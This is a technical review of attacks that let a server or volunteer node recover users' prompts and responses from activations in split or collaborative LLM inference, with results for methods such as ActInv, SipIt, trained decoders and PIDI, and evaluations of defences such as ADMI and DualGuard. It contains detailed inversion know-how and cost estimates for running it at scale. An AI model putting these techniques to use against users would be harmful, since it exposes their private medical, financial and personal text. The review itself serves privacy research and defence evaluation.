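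The table also omits Embedding Recovery, the method most similar to ActInv. The two are almost the same apart from their starting point, default distance measure and number of steps. Dong and colleagues recommend Embedding Recovery for shallow cuts and designed Token Basis Selection for deep ones. Embedding Recovery scored only 88.2 after two blocks of Llama-2. Some of ActInv's lead may therefore come from the choice of model, since Dong and colleagues also found a Qwen model easier to attack than Llama-3.

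ActInv's running time is less certain than the table suggests. Fan and Wang also report 0.2 seconds per token for every 100 steps, and conclude that 2,000 steps on a 100-token prompt take about 40 seconds. At that rate, they would take 400 seconds, which fits the table better.

They also calculate that ActInv's computation grows with the square of the prompt's length and SipIt's with the cube. The cubic growth assumes that SipIt recomputes all the earlier tokens at every step, which a key-value cache would avoid. ActInv still has a practical advantage because a graphics card can process all the positions in parallel, but a well-written search through the vocabulary might be competitive. With five local blocks of Llama-3-8B, testing every token at one position would take about 3 seconds by the same estimate used for two blocks, so a 36-token question would take under two minutes.

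The attack takes 7.2 minutes per question, so a server operator could easily use it on one person's conversations. Attacking a million questions a day would require 5,000 such cards running continuously. The operator could substantially reduce that number by stopping each attack early, since ActInv makes most of its progress in the first 1,000 steps.

### Recovering prompts from the last layer of GPT-2

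*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* includes a slower alternative to SipIt that matches activations taken after all 12 blocks of GPT-2 small. For each position, it adjusts a guessed embedding row, then tests the closest candidates in order and accepts the first that reproduces the received activation.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* reports three settings for ten-token prompts from the web, with times on an RTX A6000 card.

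| Maximum steps per token | Maximum candidates | Prompts recovered exactly | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 s |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 15.4 s |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 27.5 s |

On the same kind of activations, the attack thus fails on two-thirds of the prompts or on almost none, depending on how much computing time the attacker uses. With the candidate limit at 2,000, raising the number of steps from 250 to 2,000 increased exact recovery from about 14% to 84%. Extra steps didn't help with the hardest tokens, because the guessed row never got close enough to the right one, so the attacker had to test more candidates. The highest limit allows the attack to test up to a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary for a difficult token.

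The search was also unstable until the researchers limited the size of the gradient and reduced the step size as the search went on. Before these changes, the mismatch jumped early in the search and sent the guess in the wrong direction. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and the study did not try longer prompts.

### Do more local blocks help?

Running more blocks on the device makes these attacks harder, but in the published tests it never comes close to hiding the text. Fan and Wang measured the effect on Qwen3-0.6B by moving the cut from two local blocks to seven. ActInv was already so accurate on this model that they set the smallest half of the activation values to zero to make its task harder.

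| Local blocks | General questions, precision / recall | Medical questions, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8 / 98.9 | 99.9 / 99.6 |
| 3 | 99.3 / 97.0 | 99.6 / 98.5 |
| 4 | 95.8 / 91.1 | 98.4 / 95.3 |
| 5 | 92.9 / 85.5 | 96.9 / 91.2 |
| 6 | 86.1 / 77.1 | 93.8 / 85.2 |
| 7 | 77.7 / 69.8 | 86.8 / 75.8 |

Precision on general questions fell from 99.8% to 77.7%, but this drop reflects zeroing as well as depth. With five blocks, precision on the same questions was 92.9% with zeroing and 99.8% without it. The table therefore shows how depth makes activations damaged by zeroing harder to invert. Precision would probably fall much less with depth if the activations were intact.

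Results from deeper cuts support this. The two-stage attack lost less than six percentage points when the cut moved from block 16 of Llama-65B to block 64. Token Basis Selection scored above 96 on long medical prompts with the cut halfway through Llama-3-8B. These tests used different models, texts and scores, so their results can't be combined into a single curve of recovery against depth, but the attacks recovered most of the prompt in all of them.

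ActInv might do worse at such depths. Plain matching followed by a nearest-token search, essentially ActInv's method, recovered only 38.5% of tokens after 60 blocks of Llama-65B. Fan and Wang's claim that a simple attack is enough holds for the shallow cuts they tested, which are also the ones that phones and laptops can handle.

Fan and Wang suggest that depth hinders the attack because each block may discard some information about the prompt and because a longer chain of blocks makes the search for G harder. If the search is merely harder, a better method can succeed on activations that the server has already stored, but no future attack can recover information that the blocks have discarded.

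For intact activations, most of the evidence suggests that poor recovery from deep layers is due to the search method rather than lost information. After 60 blocks of Llama-65B, changing only the method raised token recovery from 38.5% to 88.4%. After 16 blocks of Llama-2, Embedding Recovery scored 7.6 and Token Basis Selection scored 69.1. In both cases, the weaker method missed information that the activations still contained. SipIt's perfect recovery from GPT-2's last layer is consistent with this explanation.

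On Llama-2, Token Basis Selection recovered prompts better from the activations after block 24 (F1 score of 75.3) than from those after block 16 (69.1). The later activations can't contain more information about the prompt, because the model computes them from the earlier ones. An attacker who holds the activations from block 16 could run the next eight blocks and attack the result. Dong and colleagues noticed that the search stopped improving after 20,000 steps at block 16 but kept improving until 30,000 at block 24, and they suspect that the optimisation causes the difference.

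The device destroys information when it rounds the activations, sets some to zero or adds noise. Several tokens may then fit the received row equally well, in which case the server can't tell which one the user typed, however long it searches. Fan and Wang's depth test combines this kind of loss with a harder search, so it can't show how much each contributed to the 22-point fall.

Running more blocks locally is a poor tradeoff for the user. Each extra block takes up more of the device's memory and slows down every token of the response. The attacker also has to run the extra block at every step of the search, but does so on data-centre hardware and with no deadline.

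## Recovering prompts with trained decoders or without the device's weights

The matching attacks need a copy of the device's blocks and a new search for every prompt. A trained decoder can work without either. The attacker collects activations whose text it already knows, trains a network to predict the text from the activations, and then runs that network on another user's activations. Once trained, such a decoder was far faster than ActInv in Fan and Wang's comparison. Liu and colleagues call trained decoders learning-based attacks and matching attacks optimisation-based.

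Write φ for the decoder, h_i for an activation and x_i for the token at its position. The attacker looks for

φ* = the φ that minimises Σ_i loss( φ(h_i), x_i )

where the loss is large if φ gives the right token a low probability. For a new activation h, the attacker picks the token with the highest score in φ*(h). The device's blocks don't appear in the formula. The attacker needs examples of what the blocks produce, but not their weights.

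### Where the training pairs come from

How easily an attacker gets these examples depends on the system.

| Source of pairs | Access the attacker needs | Text it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy of the blocks | Public or leaked weights | Anything, in any quantity |
| Queries through a shared network | An ordinary user account | Anything, up to the query limit |
| Responses that the server generates | The output head | The model's replies to this user |
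| Fixed instructions in each request | Knowledge of the instructions | Only those instructions |

Luo and colleagues suggest that a coordinator could shuffle equal-length prompts from many users before submitting them, so that Petals volunteers couldn't use their own prompts to collect pairs. This would suit overnight batch jobs better than chat, and Petals has no such coordinator between its users and the model.

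Generated responses help the server most when the user's blocks are private. A server that runs the output head gets about 500 labelled pairs from a 500-token response without seeing the blocks' weights, so responses undermine private blocks in the same way that they undermine a secret embedding table. The attacks below don't use these pairs, but nothing in the layout prevents a server from using them.

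The training text, whatever its source, has to resemble the target's prompts to some degree. A decoder that selects tokens from a vocabulary can't learn to output a token that never appeared in its training text.

### Decoding one position at a time

Luo and colleagues base their attacks on an observation about activations. Each activation depends on all the tokens so far, but mostly on the token at its own position:

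h_i = g(x_i) + a small shift that depends on x_1, …, x_{i−1}

After the first block of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2, replacing "dog" with "cat" in "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" changed the activations strongly at the fourth position and only slightly at later ones. Activations for the same token therefore form a cluster, whatever came before it.

The toy model shows when this works. The weight w determines how much the previous token contributes. The table lists the activation at position 2 when the previous token is a, b or c.

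| Token at position 2 | w = 0.1 | w = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 | 2.9, 4.8, 8.6 |
| b | 2.1, 2.2, 2.4 | 3.9, 5.8, 9.6 |
| c | 4.1, 4.2, 4.4 | 5.9, 7.8, 11.6 |

With w = 0.1, an attacker who has seen a few labelled examples can tell that an activation of 2.3 means b, without knowing w or the embeddings. With w = 1.9, the clusters overlap, and an activation near 5.8 could be b or c. Real clusters also spread and overlap in later blocks, but they have thousands of dimensions in which to stay separate.

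The decoder is a six-layer network that takes one activation and scores every vocabulary entry. About 200 examples of each token were enough to train it well. When the training text came from the same source as the target's prompts, the decoder recovered more than 90% of tokens at every depth that Luo and colleagues tested, including after the last block. It decodes each position separately, so a wrong token does not cause errors in later ones, and prompts can be of any length.

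Using activations from late in GPT-2, a decoder trained on Wikipedia recovered 98% of the tokens in Wikipedia prompts but 61% of those in a set of reading-comprehension questions. About a quarter of the tokens in the questions had never appeared in the training text.

An attacker with unlimited queries can fill these gaps with synthetic data. For each missing token, Luo and colleagues built 256 random sequences of varying length that ended in it, and added the resulting activations to the training data. The sequences were nonsense, but the decoder could still learn from them where that token's activations cluster. Recovery typically rose by about 20 percentage points. The next table shows the share of tokens recovered from short prompts containing names, dates and other personal details, again after training on Wikipedia.

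| Model | After first block | About halfway | After last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, 3.8 billion weights | 97.4% | 84.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.2, 1.2 billion weights | 92.1% | 89.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-2, 0.8 billion weights | 92.6% | 91.4% | 83.9% |

Luo and colleagues give a summary figure of above 90% for this attack, which is too high for the deeper cuts in this table. Fan and Wang also got a much lower score, 43, when they ran the trained predictor on activations from five blocks of Qwen3-8B. Differences in training text may explain much of the gap, since changing the training text lowered GPT-2's result from 98% to 61%.

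This decoder is clearly better at recovering personal details than older attacks that write a whole sentence from the activations. An adapted version of the sentence-embedding attack by Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues recovered 15% of tokens from Llama-3.2's last activations. It turned a question about 7 November 1960 into one about 1 January 2020. Its output still scored 0.51 out of 1 for similarity of meaning, so output can score fairly well on similarity even when the private details are wrong.

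Filling in the missing tokens took 73 million query tokens on Phi-3.5, compared with 2.4 million for the attacker with matching text. The 73 million tokens would have cost $91 to $183 at the API prices of two commercial models in late 2024, a small sum for a decoder that works on every later user of the same blocks.

### Attacking with very few queries

Luo and colleagues' weakest attacker has no sample text and may be limited to submitting each vocabulary entry once. Submitting all 32,064 tokens in Phi-3.5's vocabulary costs 4 to 8 cents at the same prices. The attacker shuffles the whole vocabulary into one sequence, submits it, and records one labelled activation per token. The attacker then works through the target's activations in three phases.

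1. **Nearest neighbour.** The attacker measures the distance from each target activation to the labelled ones and takes the closest token, but only if it is clearly closer than the alternatives. Each accepted activation joins the labelled set.
2. **Classifier.** The attacker trains a decoder on the enlarged set and again accepts only confident predictions. It can repeat this phase as the set grows.
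3. **Language model.** For each remaining gap, GPT-2 or another public model chooses among the five closest tokens from the first phase. It works from left to right and keeps the six most plausible versions of the sentence.

The contribution of each phase depends on depth. These results are for Wikipedia text on a 36-block GPT-2, with eight examples per token.

| Phases used | Block 1 | Block 10 | Block 19 | Block 28 | Block 36 |
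|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour only | 97.6% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 24.6% | 4.0% |
| With classifier | 99.1% | 85.5% | 68.7% | 51.7% | 16.5% |
| With classifier and language model | 99.3% | 87.9% | 70.1% | 58.6% | 20.3% |

After one block, simple distances are almost enough to recover the prompt. After more blocks, the clusters overlap, and the classifier can separate some that distances alone can't. The language model adds little at any depth because it can't repair a sentence that is missing most of its key words.

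With only one example per token, the attack still recovered 92% of Wikipedia tokens after the first block of Phi-3.5 and 87% after the first block of Llama-3.2. Halfway through the models, recovery fell to 40% and 51%, and after the last block to 14% and 13%. Sixteen examples per token raised the halfway figures to 60% and 70%. Cutting the model at a deeper block therefore helps protect prompts from an attacker with so few examples, but the shallow cuts that a phone can handle give almost no protection.

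The errors also tend to fall on unimportant words. For example, a question about Yugoslavia's anthem was recovered from GPT-2's first block as "When was and word 'Slavs' used in and national anthem".

All of these tests used open models with at most 36 blocks. Luo and colleagues saw similar clusters in the 80-block Llama-3.1-70B and expect the attacks to work there, but did not run the attacks on it.

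### Translating whole prompts

Dong and colleagues treat recovering the prompt as a translation problem. Their decoder is T5, a public model often used for translation, with an added layer that converts the activations to T5's input width. It takes the activations for the whole prompt as input and generates the text. To train it, the attacker needs pairs of prompts and their activations, but not the device's weights.

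They tested it on activations from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, after training it on short instructions. F1 again counts matching tokens regardless of order.

| Test prompts | Average length | F1 | Recovered without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as training | 26 tokens | 96.9 | 61.4% |
| NoRobots, general requests | 89 tokens | 65.8 | 13.0% |
| SyntheticGPT | 177 tokens | 72.9 | 0% |

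On short prompts like those it was trained on, the decoder did better than the same team's white-box attacks did on Llama-2. The prompts in the other two collections are both longer and different in style, so the table can't show whether length or style reduced the decoder's performance more.

To recover long prompts, Dong and colleagues trained T5 on about 9,500 general requests and tested it on the longest prompts from a mental-health and a coding collection. On the 70-billion-weight Llama-3.3, the best F1 was 90.8 for mental health and 60.4 for coding. On the 8-billion-weight model, the coding output was meaningless, and longer training did not help. The general requests used for training apparently resemble patients' accounts much more than programming problems.

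T5 makes different mistakes from the matching attacks. Where Token Basis Selection fails, it leaves stray symbols and foreign words that show where the errors are. T5 writes fluent text but sometimes leaves out whole sentences, especially from the middle or end. The server can tell from the number of rows that text is missing, but not what the text was.

### Do private local weights protect the text?

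Cunningham claims that reconstructing the input is "computationally intractable without access to the embedding matrices". Cunningham's own attack is evidence against this, because its decoder uses neither those matrices nor the weights of the local blocks. Cunningham trained the decoder, a three-layer network, on about 880 pairs of activations and tokens and tested it on another 221.

| Local blocks | Top choice correct | Correct token in top five |
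|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 44.3% | 49.8% |
| 6 | 44.8% | 56.6% |
| 8 | 34.8% | 46.2% |

Cunningham describes the fall from 59% to 35% as a tunable tradeoff between privacy and speed, and calls extra local blocks the most effective defence measured. The experiment is too small to support much of this. Results varied by about 10 percentage points between runs, so the true difference between two and eight blocks could be between about 4 and 44 points.

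The training set is a bigger problem than the test set. The decoder has roughly 78 million weights and chooses among 32,000 tokens, but its training data contained at most 880 different tokens, so it could not have learned to predict any others. With two local blocks, allowing five guesses instead of one raised its success rate by only 3 points, as one would expect if it could identify most of the tokens in its training data and none of the rest. The 59% may therefore depend more on how many test tokens also occurred in the training set than on how much two blocks hide. Cunningham does call the result a lower bound and expects more than 10,000 samples to give higher and steadier accuracy.

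Stronger attacks on the same model suggest that depth has a much smaller effect. Politis and Pappas ran a step-limited version of SipIt on Mistral-7B-Instruct, cutting the model after block 1, 4 or 8. Average recovery stayed between 77% and 85%, although they used only ten documents per setting and gave the attacker the weights.

For public models, Cunningham proposes fine-tuning the local blocks privately. Whether this helps depends on the attack, because an attacker who can get pairs from the fine-tuned blocks can train a decoder on them without the weights. Cunningham expects an adaptive attacker to do this if the user only adds random changes to the weights, but an attacker could do the same with carefully trained private weights.

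Without such pairs, the attacker has to start from a related public model. To find one, Dong and colleagues trained a small network for each known model to compress and reconstruct that model's activations. The network for Llama-3 reconstructed activations from models derived from Llama-3 well and those from unrelated models badly. In a test with three model families, this method identified the right base model almost every time.

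The attacker can then fine-tune the base model until its activations resemble the target's, and run a matching attack on the copy. The fine-tuning again requires the target's activations for known text. Dong and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to attack a medical fine-tune of that model and its successor, Llama-3.1, at block 16, and scored the attacks by F1.

| Target | Prompts | Base model as published | Base model trained to imitate target |
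|---|---|---|---|
| Medical fine-tune | Mental health | 32.1 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1 | Mental health | 27.5 | 30.8 |
| Medical fine-tune | Coding | 18.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1 | Coding | 15.6 | 16.7 |

Token Basis Selection had scored 90.6 on the mental-health prompts with the exact weights and the same settings. So private fine-tuning greatly weakened this attack, and imitation recovered only a little of the lost score. Matching attacks become less accurate because they search for embeddings that closely reproduce the activations, and even small errors in the weights shift which embeddings they find.

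Other attacks work much better. In the grey-box case of *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, the attack alternates between improving its guess of the prompt and its estimate of the other participants' add-on matrices. It recovered 85.4% of tokens from Guanaco-65B, a fine-tuned Llama, compared with 88.4% from Llama-65B at the deepest cut when the attacker knew everything.

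Trained decoders seem to work even when the model's weights are private and the attacker doesn't estimate them. Dong and colleagues trained T5 on Llama-3.1's activations, then applied it unchanged to Llama-3's. It scored 78.6 on mental-health prompts, about the same as on Llama-3.1, and 40.6 on coding prompts.

*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (2024) introduced a similar decoder for attackers who know only the public weights while the user fine-tunes a private version. Politis and Pappas tested an adapted decoder on GPT-2. Trained only on the public blocks, it recovered 91.7% of tokens from the fine-tuned model's activations after block 6. The original attack also has a second stage that uses gradients, so that stage works only during training.

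The same explanation plausibly covers all these results. As with a private embedding table, fine-tuning can't move a token's cluster far unless the server's blocks change too. A decoder needs only each cluster's rough position, whereas a matching attack needs its exact position. Fine-tuning two local blocks would probably move the clusters less than the heavy retraining between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 did.

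Keeping the weights private still helps because it rules out exact matching and forces the attacker to find training pairs or a close relative of the model. Cunningham also suggests randomly varying the number of local blocks, so that an attacker needs a decoder for each depth. But each decoder takes little compute to train, and Cunningham concedes that the size of the activations may reveal the depth.

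### What a recovery rate measures

Cunningham's 59% and Luo and colleagues' 92% come from different models, texts and training sets, so the difference between them is weak evidence of which system is safer. Politis and Pappas measured how much the choice of text alone can matter by attacking GPT-2 after block 6 with the same simple decoder on three kinds of short passages. They compared the decoder with always guessing the most common token in the attacker's sample text.

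| Text | Guessing | Attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 20.31% | 64.94% | 44.63 points |
| Synthetic clinical notes | 6.25% | 100.00% | 93.75 points |
| Wikipedia | 2.64% | 63.25% | 60.61 points |

Code has a slightly higher raw recovery rate than Wikipedia, but its rate is 16 points lower after subtracting what a blind guess achieves. Cunningham compares recovery with uniform random guessing, which gets 0.003% of tokens right. That baseline is too low, since Cunningham estimates that always guessing common tokens would get about 3% to 5% right.

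Politis and Pappas generated their clinical notes from templates, so the same phrases recur often, and real patients' records would be less regular. The perfect score on these notes therefore doesn't show that medical text is unusually exposed. Passage length also matters. The same kind of attack recovered 90% of tokens from 128-token Wikipedia passages, perhaps partly because longer passages gave the decoder more to learn from.

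The attacker's effort can change the result as much as the text does. The simple decoder is a single matrix that turns an activation into an estimated embedding row, and the attacker then looks up the nearest token. This method can recover tokens that were absent from the decoder's training data, which Cunningham's decoder can't do. The attack that recovered 94.2% of tokens from the fine-tuned GPT-2 at the same depth also began with such a matrix, fitted on only 32 passages of 32 tokens. It then ran the 32 best candidates for each position through the public blocks to see which matched the activation. It recovered about 31 percentage points more tokens than the matrix alone did on Wikipedia, although the passages were different. A defence tested only against the matrix might therefore look much better than it is.

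The measured success of an attack also depends on whether one counts tokens or whole passages. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) points out that, in the same experiment, the attacker got 94.2% of tokens right but only 13.7% of the 32-token passages completely right. The two figures are consistent, since if errors were independent, the chance of getting all 32 tokens right would be 0.942³², or about 15%. Counting only whole passages can understate the leak. One defence that blends each vector with a decoy prevented almost every exact reconstruction, yet the attacker still recovered 83% to 91% of tokens.

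In *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, Politis and Pappas (2026) re-examined four of their own research campaigns. In one, the code had paired each activation with the next token instead of its own. The test therefore measured how well an attacker could predict the next token, so its results could not support the claim that the activations hid the current one.

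In another campaign, only 4 of 24 required attacks passed a check before the defences were tested. An attack should succeed on unprotected data and fail on data with shuffled labels; otherwise, its failure against a defence isn't evidence that the defence works. The four working attacks still exposed leaks in 13 of the 19 designs. Politis and Pappas chose these cases because they already knew something had gone wrong, so the cases don't show how common such mistakes are elsewhere.

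Even when a sound attack fails, the result shows only that this attack did not work with the data and effort used. *Unveiling the Depth-Performance Dilemma in Split-federated Fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) trains small decoders at different cuts of GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B and subtracts their recovery rate from 100 to get a score. It labels a score of 100 "full privacy", but a stronger decoder could lower that score without any change to the system.

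The LLM-Attack Suite sets a stricter test. For every attack, it computes

excess = 100 × (upper confidence limit on recovery − recovery by guessing)

A defence passes if the largest excess is at most one percentage point in at least three runs, and if the same kind of attack succeeds without the defence. Using the upper limit makes the excess larger for small samples. With 768 tokens, an attack that does no better than guessing has an excess of 2.3 to 3.9 points. With 221 tokens and a 4% guessing rate, the excess would be almost 5 points, so even a perfect defence would fail a test as small as Cunningham's.

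## What the server learns about the response

Most of these attacks target the prompt. Fan and Wang do not study the response because, in the layout they examine, the server generates it. This is a large gap for the user, since a reply to a medical question usually names the condition, and a summary of a contract repeats its terms.

Some systems built on trusted hardware also expose the response. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design that processed the prompt inside a protected virtual machine but generated the response on ordinary cloud hardware, so the provider received it in plain text.

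### One decode step in each layout

Suppose the model has continued "It is in the spirit" with "of", and the next token will be "the".

| Layout | Server receives | Server sends back | What the server learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | Nothing new, as it already has "of" | "the" | Reads "the" directly |
| Table and first blocks | Activation for "of" | "the" | Reads "the" directly |
| Both ends | Activation for "of" | Activation from the last middle block | Can estimate "the" |
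| Volunteers (Petals) | Embedding row for "of" (first volunteer) | Final activation (last volunteer) | The first can look up "of"; the last can estimate "the" |

The first volunteer in a Petals chain can therefore read the response exactly, one step late.

If both ends are local, write t for the row that the server returns. With two last blocks on the device, the device computes

scores = H( B_Q( B_{Q−1}( t ) ) )

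and picks "the". At the next step, it sends the server the activation for "the". The server therefore handles two rows related to each response token: the one that leads to its score, and the one the device sends after choosing it. The final token is an exception, because the device never feeds it back into the model.

### Reading the returned activations

The server can recover the response by running the last blocks and output head forwards, as the device does, whereas recovering the prompt requires working backwards through the device's first blocks. For Llama-3-8B with two last blocks on the device, recovering the response takes about 1.9 billion operations per token, or 13% of a full pass through the model. If the weights of the last blocks and output head are public and the device always picks the highest-scoring token, the server gets the same response as the device, apart from rare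 differences due to rounding. Moving more of the last blocks to the device doesn't prevent this.

If the device draws tokens at random, the server has the scores but not the token drawn. It could then run the few most likely tokens through the first blocks and check which output matches the next activation it receives.

After private fine-tuning, the server has only an approximate copy of the last blocks and output head, but that copy can still rank the tokens correctly. In this toy example, the server returns the row (0.9, 0.3) and the device has only an output head.

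| Token | Public weights | Score | Private weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 0.90 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.84 |
| no | (0, 1) | 0.30 | (0.1, 1) | 0.39 |
| maybe | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.60 | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.63 |

Both versions pick "yes".

In *DualGuard*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this attack on three small models during split fine-tuning. They fed the server's output into the public version of the last blocks and output head, then compared the predictions with the private training text using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. For Qwen2-1.5B on school mathematics problems, the public version scored 85.9 and the user's fine-tuned version scored 86.1. Across 12 combinations of model and task, the public version scored at most 9 points lower than the fine-tuned one.

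Noise on the input side gives the response only limited protection. On Llama-3.2-1B and the same problems, one noise method cut a trained decoder's score for recovering the input from 84.3 to 0.4, but the public last part of the model still scored 60.5 for recovering the output. The user's own version scored only 69.3 with that noise.

*NOIR* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for private code generation, describes the same attack and a second way for the server to learn the response. The server can recover the prompt, then run the whole model on it to regenerate the code. Protecting the response therefore requires protecting the prompt as well.

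### An attack on both sides

*From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) measures prompt and response leakage separately. In its setting, a user fine-tunes a model jointly with the server and then uses it for private questions. The device runs the embedding layer, the first four and last four blocks, and the output head. The server knows the original weights of the whole model and the fine-tuned weights of the middle blocks, but not the fine-tuned weights on the device. It also has 50 examples from the user's training data, which is a generous assumption.

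The PIDI attack has two stages. The first stage guesses the response by running the activations the server returns through the public last blocks and output head. It separately guesses the prompt by applying a small trained decoder to the activations the server receives.

The second stage improves both guesses by matching activations. This works for the response as well as the prompt because the device has sent an activation for every response token except the last. Matching a long text all at once is difficult, so PIDI matches one patch of 50 tokens at a time, holding the earlier patches fixed, and then adjusts the whole text together. Longer patches made prompt recovery worse but hardly affected response recovery, while shorter patches took much more time.

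The tests covered three models and 200 examples each of questions about company filings, medical questions and general instructions. The scores below are for Llama3-8B and use BLEU, which measures overlap with the original wording on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Finance, prompt / response | Medical, prompt / response | General, prompt / response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public last part only | 0 / 0.836 | 0 / 0.522 | 0 / 0.783 |
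| Trained decoder only | 0.557 / 0.138 | 0.893 / 0.181 | 0.600 / 0.014 |
| Matching only | 0.270 / 0.354 | 0.214 / 0.339 | 0.002 / 0.002 |
| PIDI | 0.873 / 0.893 | 0.931 / 0.831 | 0.953 / 0.916 |

The simplest attack recovers most of the finance and general responses without training or search, but it does worse on medical responses. Gu and colleagues attribute its errors to fine-tuning and to random sampling of tokens. The second stage corrects many of these errors.

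The matching-only baseline in the table is probably weak. ActInv, which uses the same basic idea, did far better on Qwen3-8B using the exact weights, up to twice as many steps, and ten times the learning rate. PIDI's lead over plain matching may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

Running more blocks on the device protected the prompt more than the response. These PIDI scores are for Llama3.2-3B on the finance questions.

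| Local blocks at each end | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.954 | 0.946 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.891 |
| 5 | 0.726 | 0.842 |
| 6 | 0.623 | 0.828 |

Cunningham recommends adding the same number of blocks at each end, but these results suggest that the extra last blocks do little unless the user also changes their weights substantially.

### Defending both ends

Gu and colleagues' defence, ADMI, trains the device's part of the model to differ from the public version in three ways.

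On the input side, a small network turns each activation into a set of means μ and spreads σ, draws random numbers from them, and converts the result back into an activation for the server. Training adds a penalty for each activation:

½ × Σ_j ( μ_j² + σ_j² − log σ_j² − 1 )

The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1. The random draw then does not depend on the text, so a lower penalty means less information gets through.

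On the output side, a second penalty grows when the private last blocks and output head make the same predictions as the public ones from the same activations. This pushes the private version away from the one the server has. The third change is an adapter that combines the activations the server returns with information the device kept from its own noise-free activations. The adapter helps the model answer well despite the noise, and it probably also makes the returned activations less useful on their own.

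Training starts with a short warm-up in which the device sends activations but no gradients. The user and server then fine-tune the model together.

In their main comparison, Gu and colleagues score each defence against PIDI alone, which can understate the leak. With a defence that blurs only the input side, PIDI scored 0.033 on Llama3-8B's finance responses, while running the public last part alone scored 0.800. PIDI starts from that same guess, but its matching stage apparently makes the guess worse by fitting it to blurred activations. A real attacker could keep the first guess. The next table therefore shows the highest response score from three attacks: PIDI, the public last part alone, and an attack that uses only the input side.

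| Defence | Llama3-8B, finance | Llama3.2-3B, medical | Qwen2.5-7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.893 | 0.851 | 0.975 |
| Input-side blurring | 0.800 | 0.376 | 0.733 |
| DualGuard | 0.860 | 0.623 | 0.938 |
| ADMI | 0.035 | 0.348 | 0.757 |

ADMI kept the response score below 0.04 in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset; the last two columns show the exceptions. On Qwen's general responses, the public last part scored 0.757 with ADMI and 0.807 without any defence, so ADMI barely protected those responses against the simplest attack. It protected prompts more consistently, with no score above 0.074.

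Where ADMI worked, recovery of names and other sensitive details followed the same pattern as recovery of the overall text. For Qwen on the finance data, a score for recovering these details fell from 0.839 to 0.000, compared with 0.002 for random text.

DualGuard, the earlier defence by Liu and colleagues, is also meant to move the device's weights away from the public ones. In their tests, the attack with the public last part always scored below 6 out of 100. Gu and colleagues found that DualGuard gave almost no protection to Llama3-8B's finance responses, where the same attack scored 0.839 with it and 0.836 without. They argue that the large middle part pulls the last blocks back towards their public weights during joint training. Liu and colleagues had seen this happen when they removed the penalty meant to prevent it, and the attack's score rose back to at least 80. The two papers used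 different models and settings, so DualGuard may just need careful tuning for each model.

ADMI slowed generation by 18% on Qwen2.5-7B and 25% on Llama3-8B, and lengthened training by 57% and 27%, respectively. Its effect on answer quality varied. On general instructions, a score for overlap with the reference answers fell from 0.220 to 0.155 for Llama3.2-3B but rose from 0.176 to 0.205 for Llama3-8B.

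The study covers attacks only during inference, although the server also receives gradients during joint fine-tuning. The attacks also rely on the public weights of the two ends of the model, so their low scores do not show that a decoder trained on activations from the defended model would fail.

### Dividing the output head

Another way to involve the device is to share the output head between the two machines. Li and colleagues divide the final activation h into a short part for the device and a long part for the server. Each machine multiplies its part by the matching rows of the output head's weights W, and the device adds the results:

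scores = h_device × W_device + ( h_server × W_server + b )

The last term, b, is a fixed adjustment for each token. In the prototype, the device handles 96 of the 4,096 numbers and the server handles the other 4,000. With a vocabulary of 150,000, the device's share of the weights takes 29 MB at 16 bits per weight, compared with 1.2 GB for the whole output head.

The server can read the response because the device sends it every chosen token in plain form, as well as the drafts. Li and colleagues list the chosen tokens among the data visible to the server. The device sees the complete scores and picks each token. The server doesn't compute these scores in normal operation, but it does compute the whole final activation, including the 96 numbers assigned to the device. It could compute the scores if it had the device's share of the weights, and might often guess the top token without it.

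Giving the device a larger share of the output head therefore doesn't hide the response. Li and colleagues tried giving the device up to 512 of the 4,096 numbers, which raised the time per token from 96 to 109 milliseconds.

Draft tokens can also reveal things that the response leaves out. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a related arrangement in which a small local model reads a private document and drafts an answer, while the cloud model gets the question but not the document. The researchers put a six-digit account code in the document. The final answer never contained the code, but in 5 of 48 sessions the device sent all six digits to the cloud in rejected drafts. The paper proposes a protocol that sends the cloud only the parts of the answer the user sees. This stops the leak, but the cloud still receives the answer.

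### What it costs to keep the output head on the device

For Llama-3-8B, the output head is as large as the embedding table, but the device has to multiply by the whole head for every token. That takes about 1 billion operations, more than two transformer blocks need. A phone with 50 GB per second of memory bandwidth would need 21 milliseconds per token just to read the head's weights. Large vocabularies make this worse. In Cunningham's test with Mistral NeMo 12B, the table and output head take up about 2.7 GB of the 4.9 GB on the device.

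Models that use the same matrix for the embedding table and the output head need only one copy on the device, so keeping the output head there takes almost no extra memory. But keeping either secret then requires keeping both secret, as in the system by Yukhimchuk and colleagues. If the output head of such a model were divided between the device and the server, the server would also have most of the embedding table. With Li and colleagues' proportions, it would have 4,000 of the 4,096 numbers in every row, easily enough to identify tokens from unaltered embeddings.

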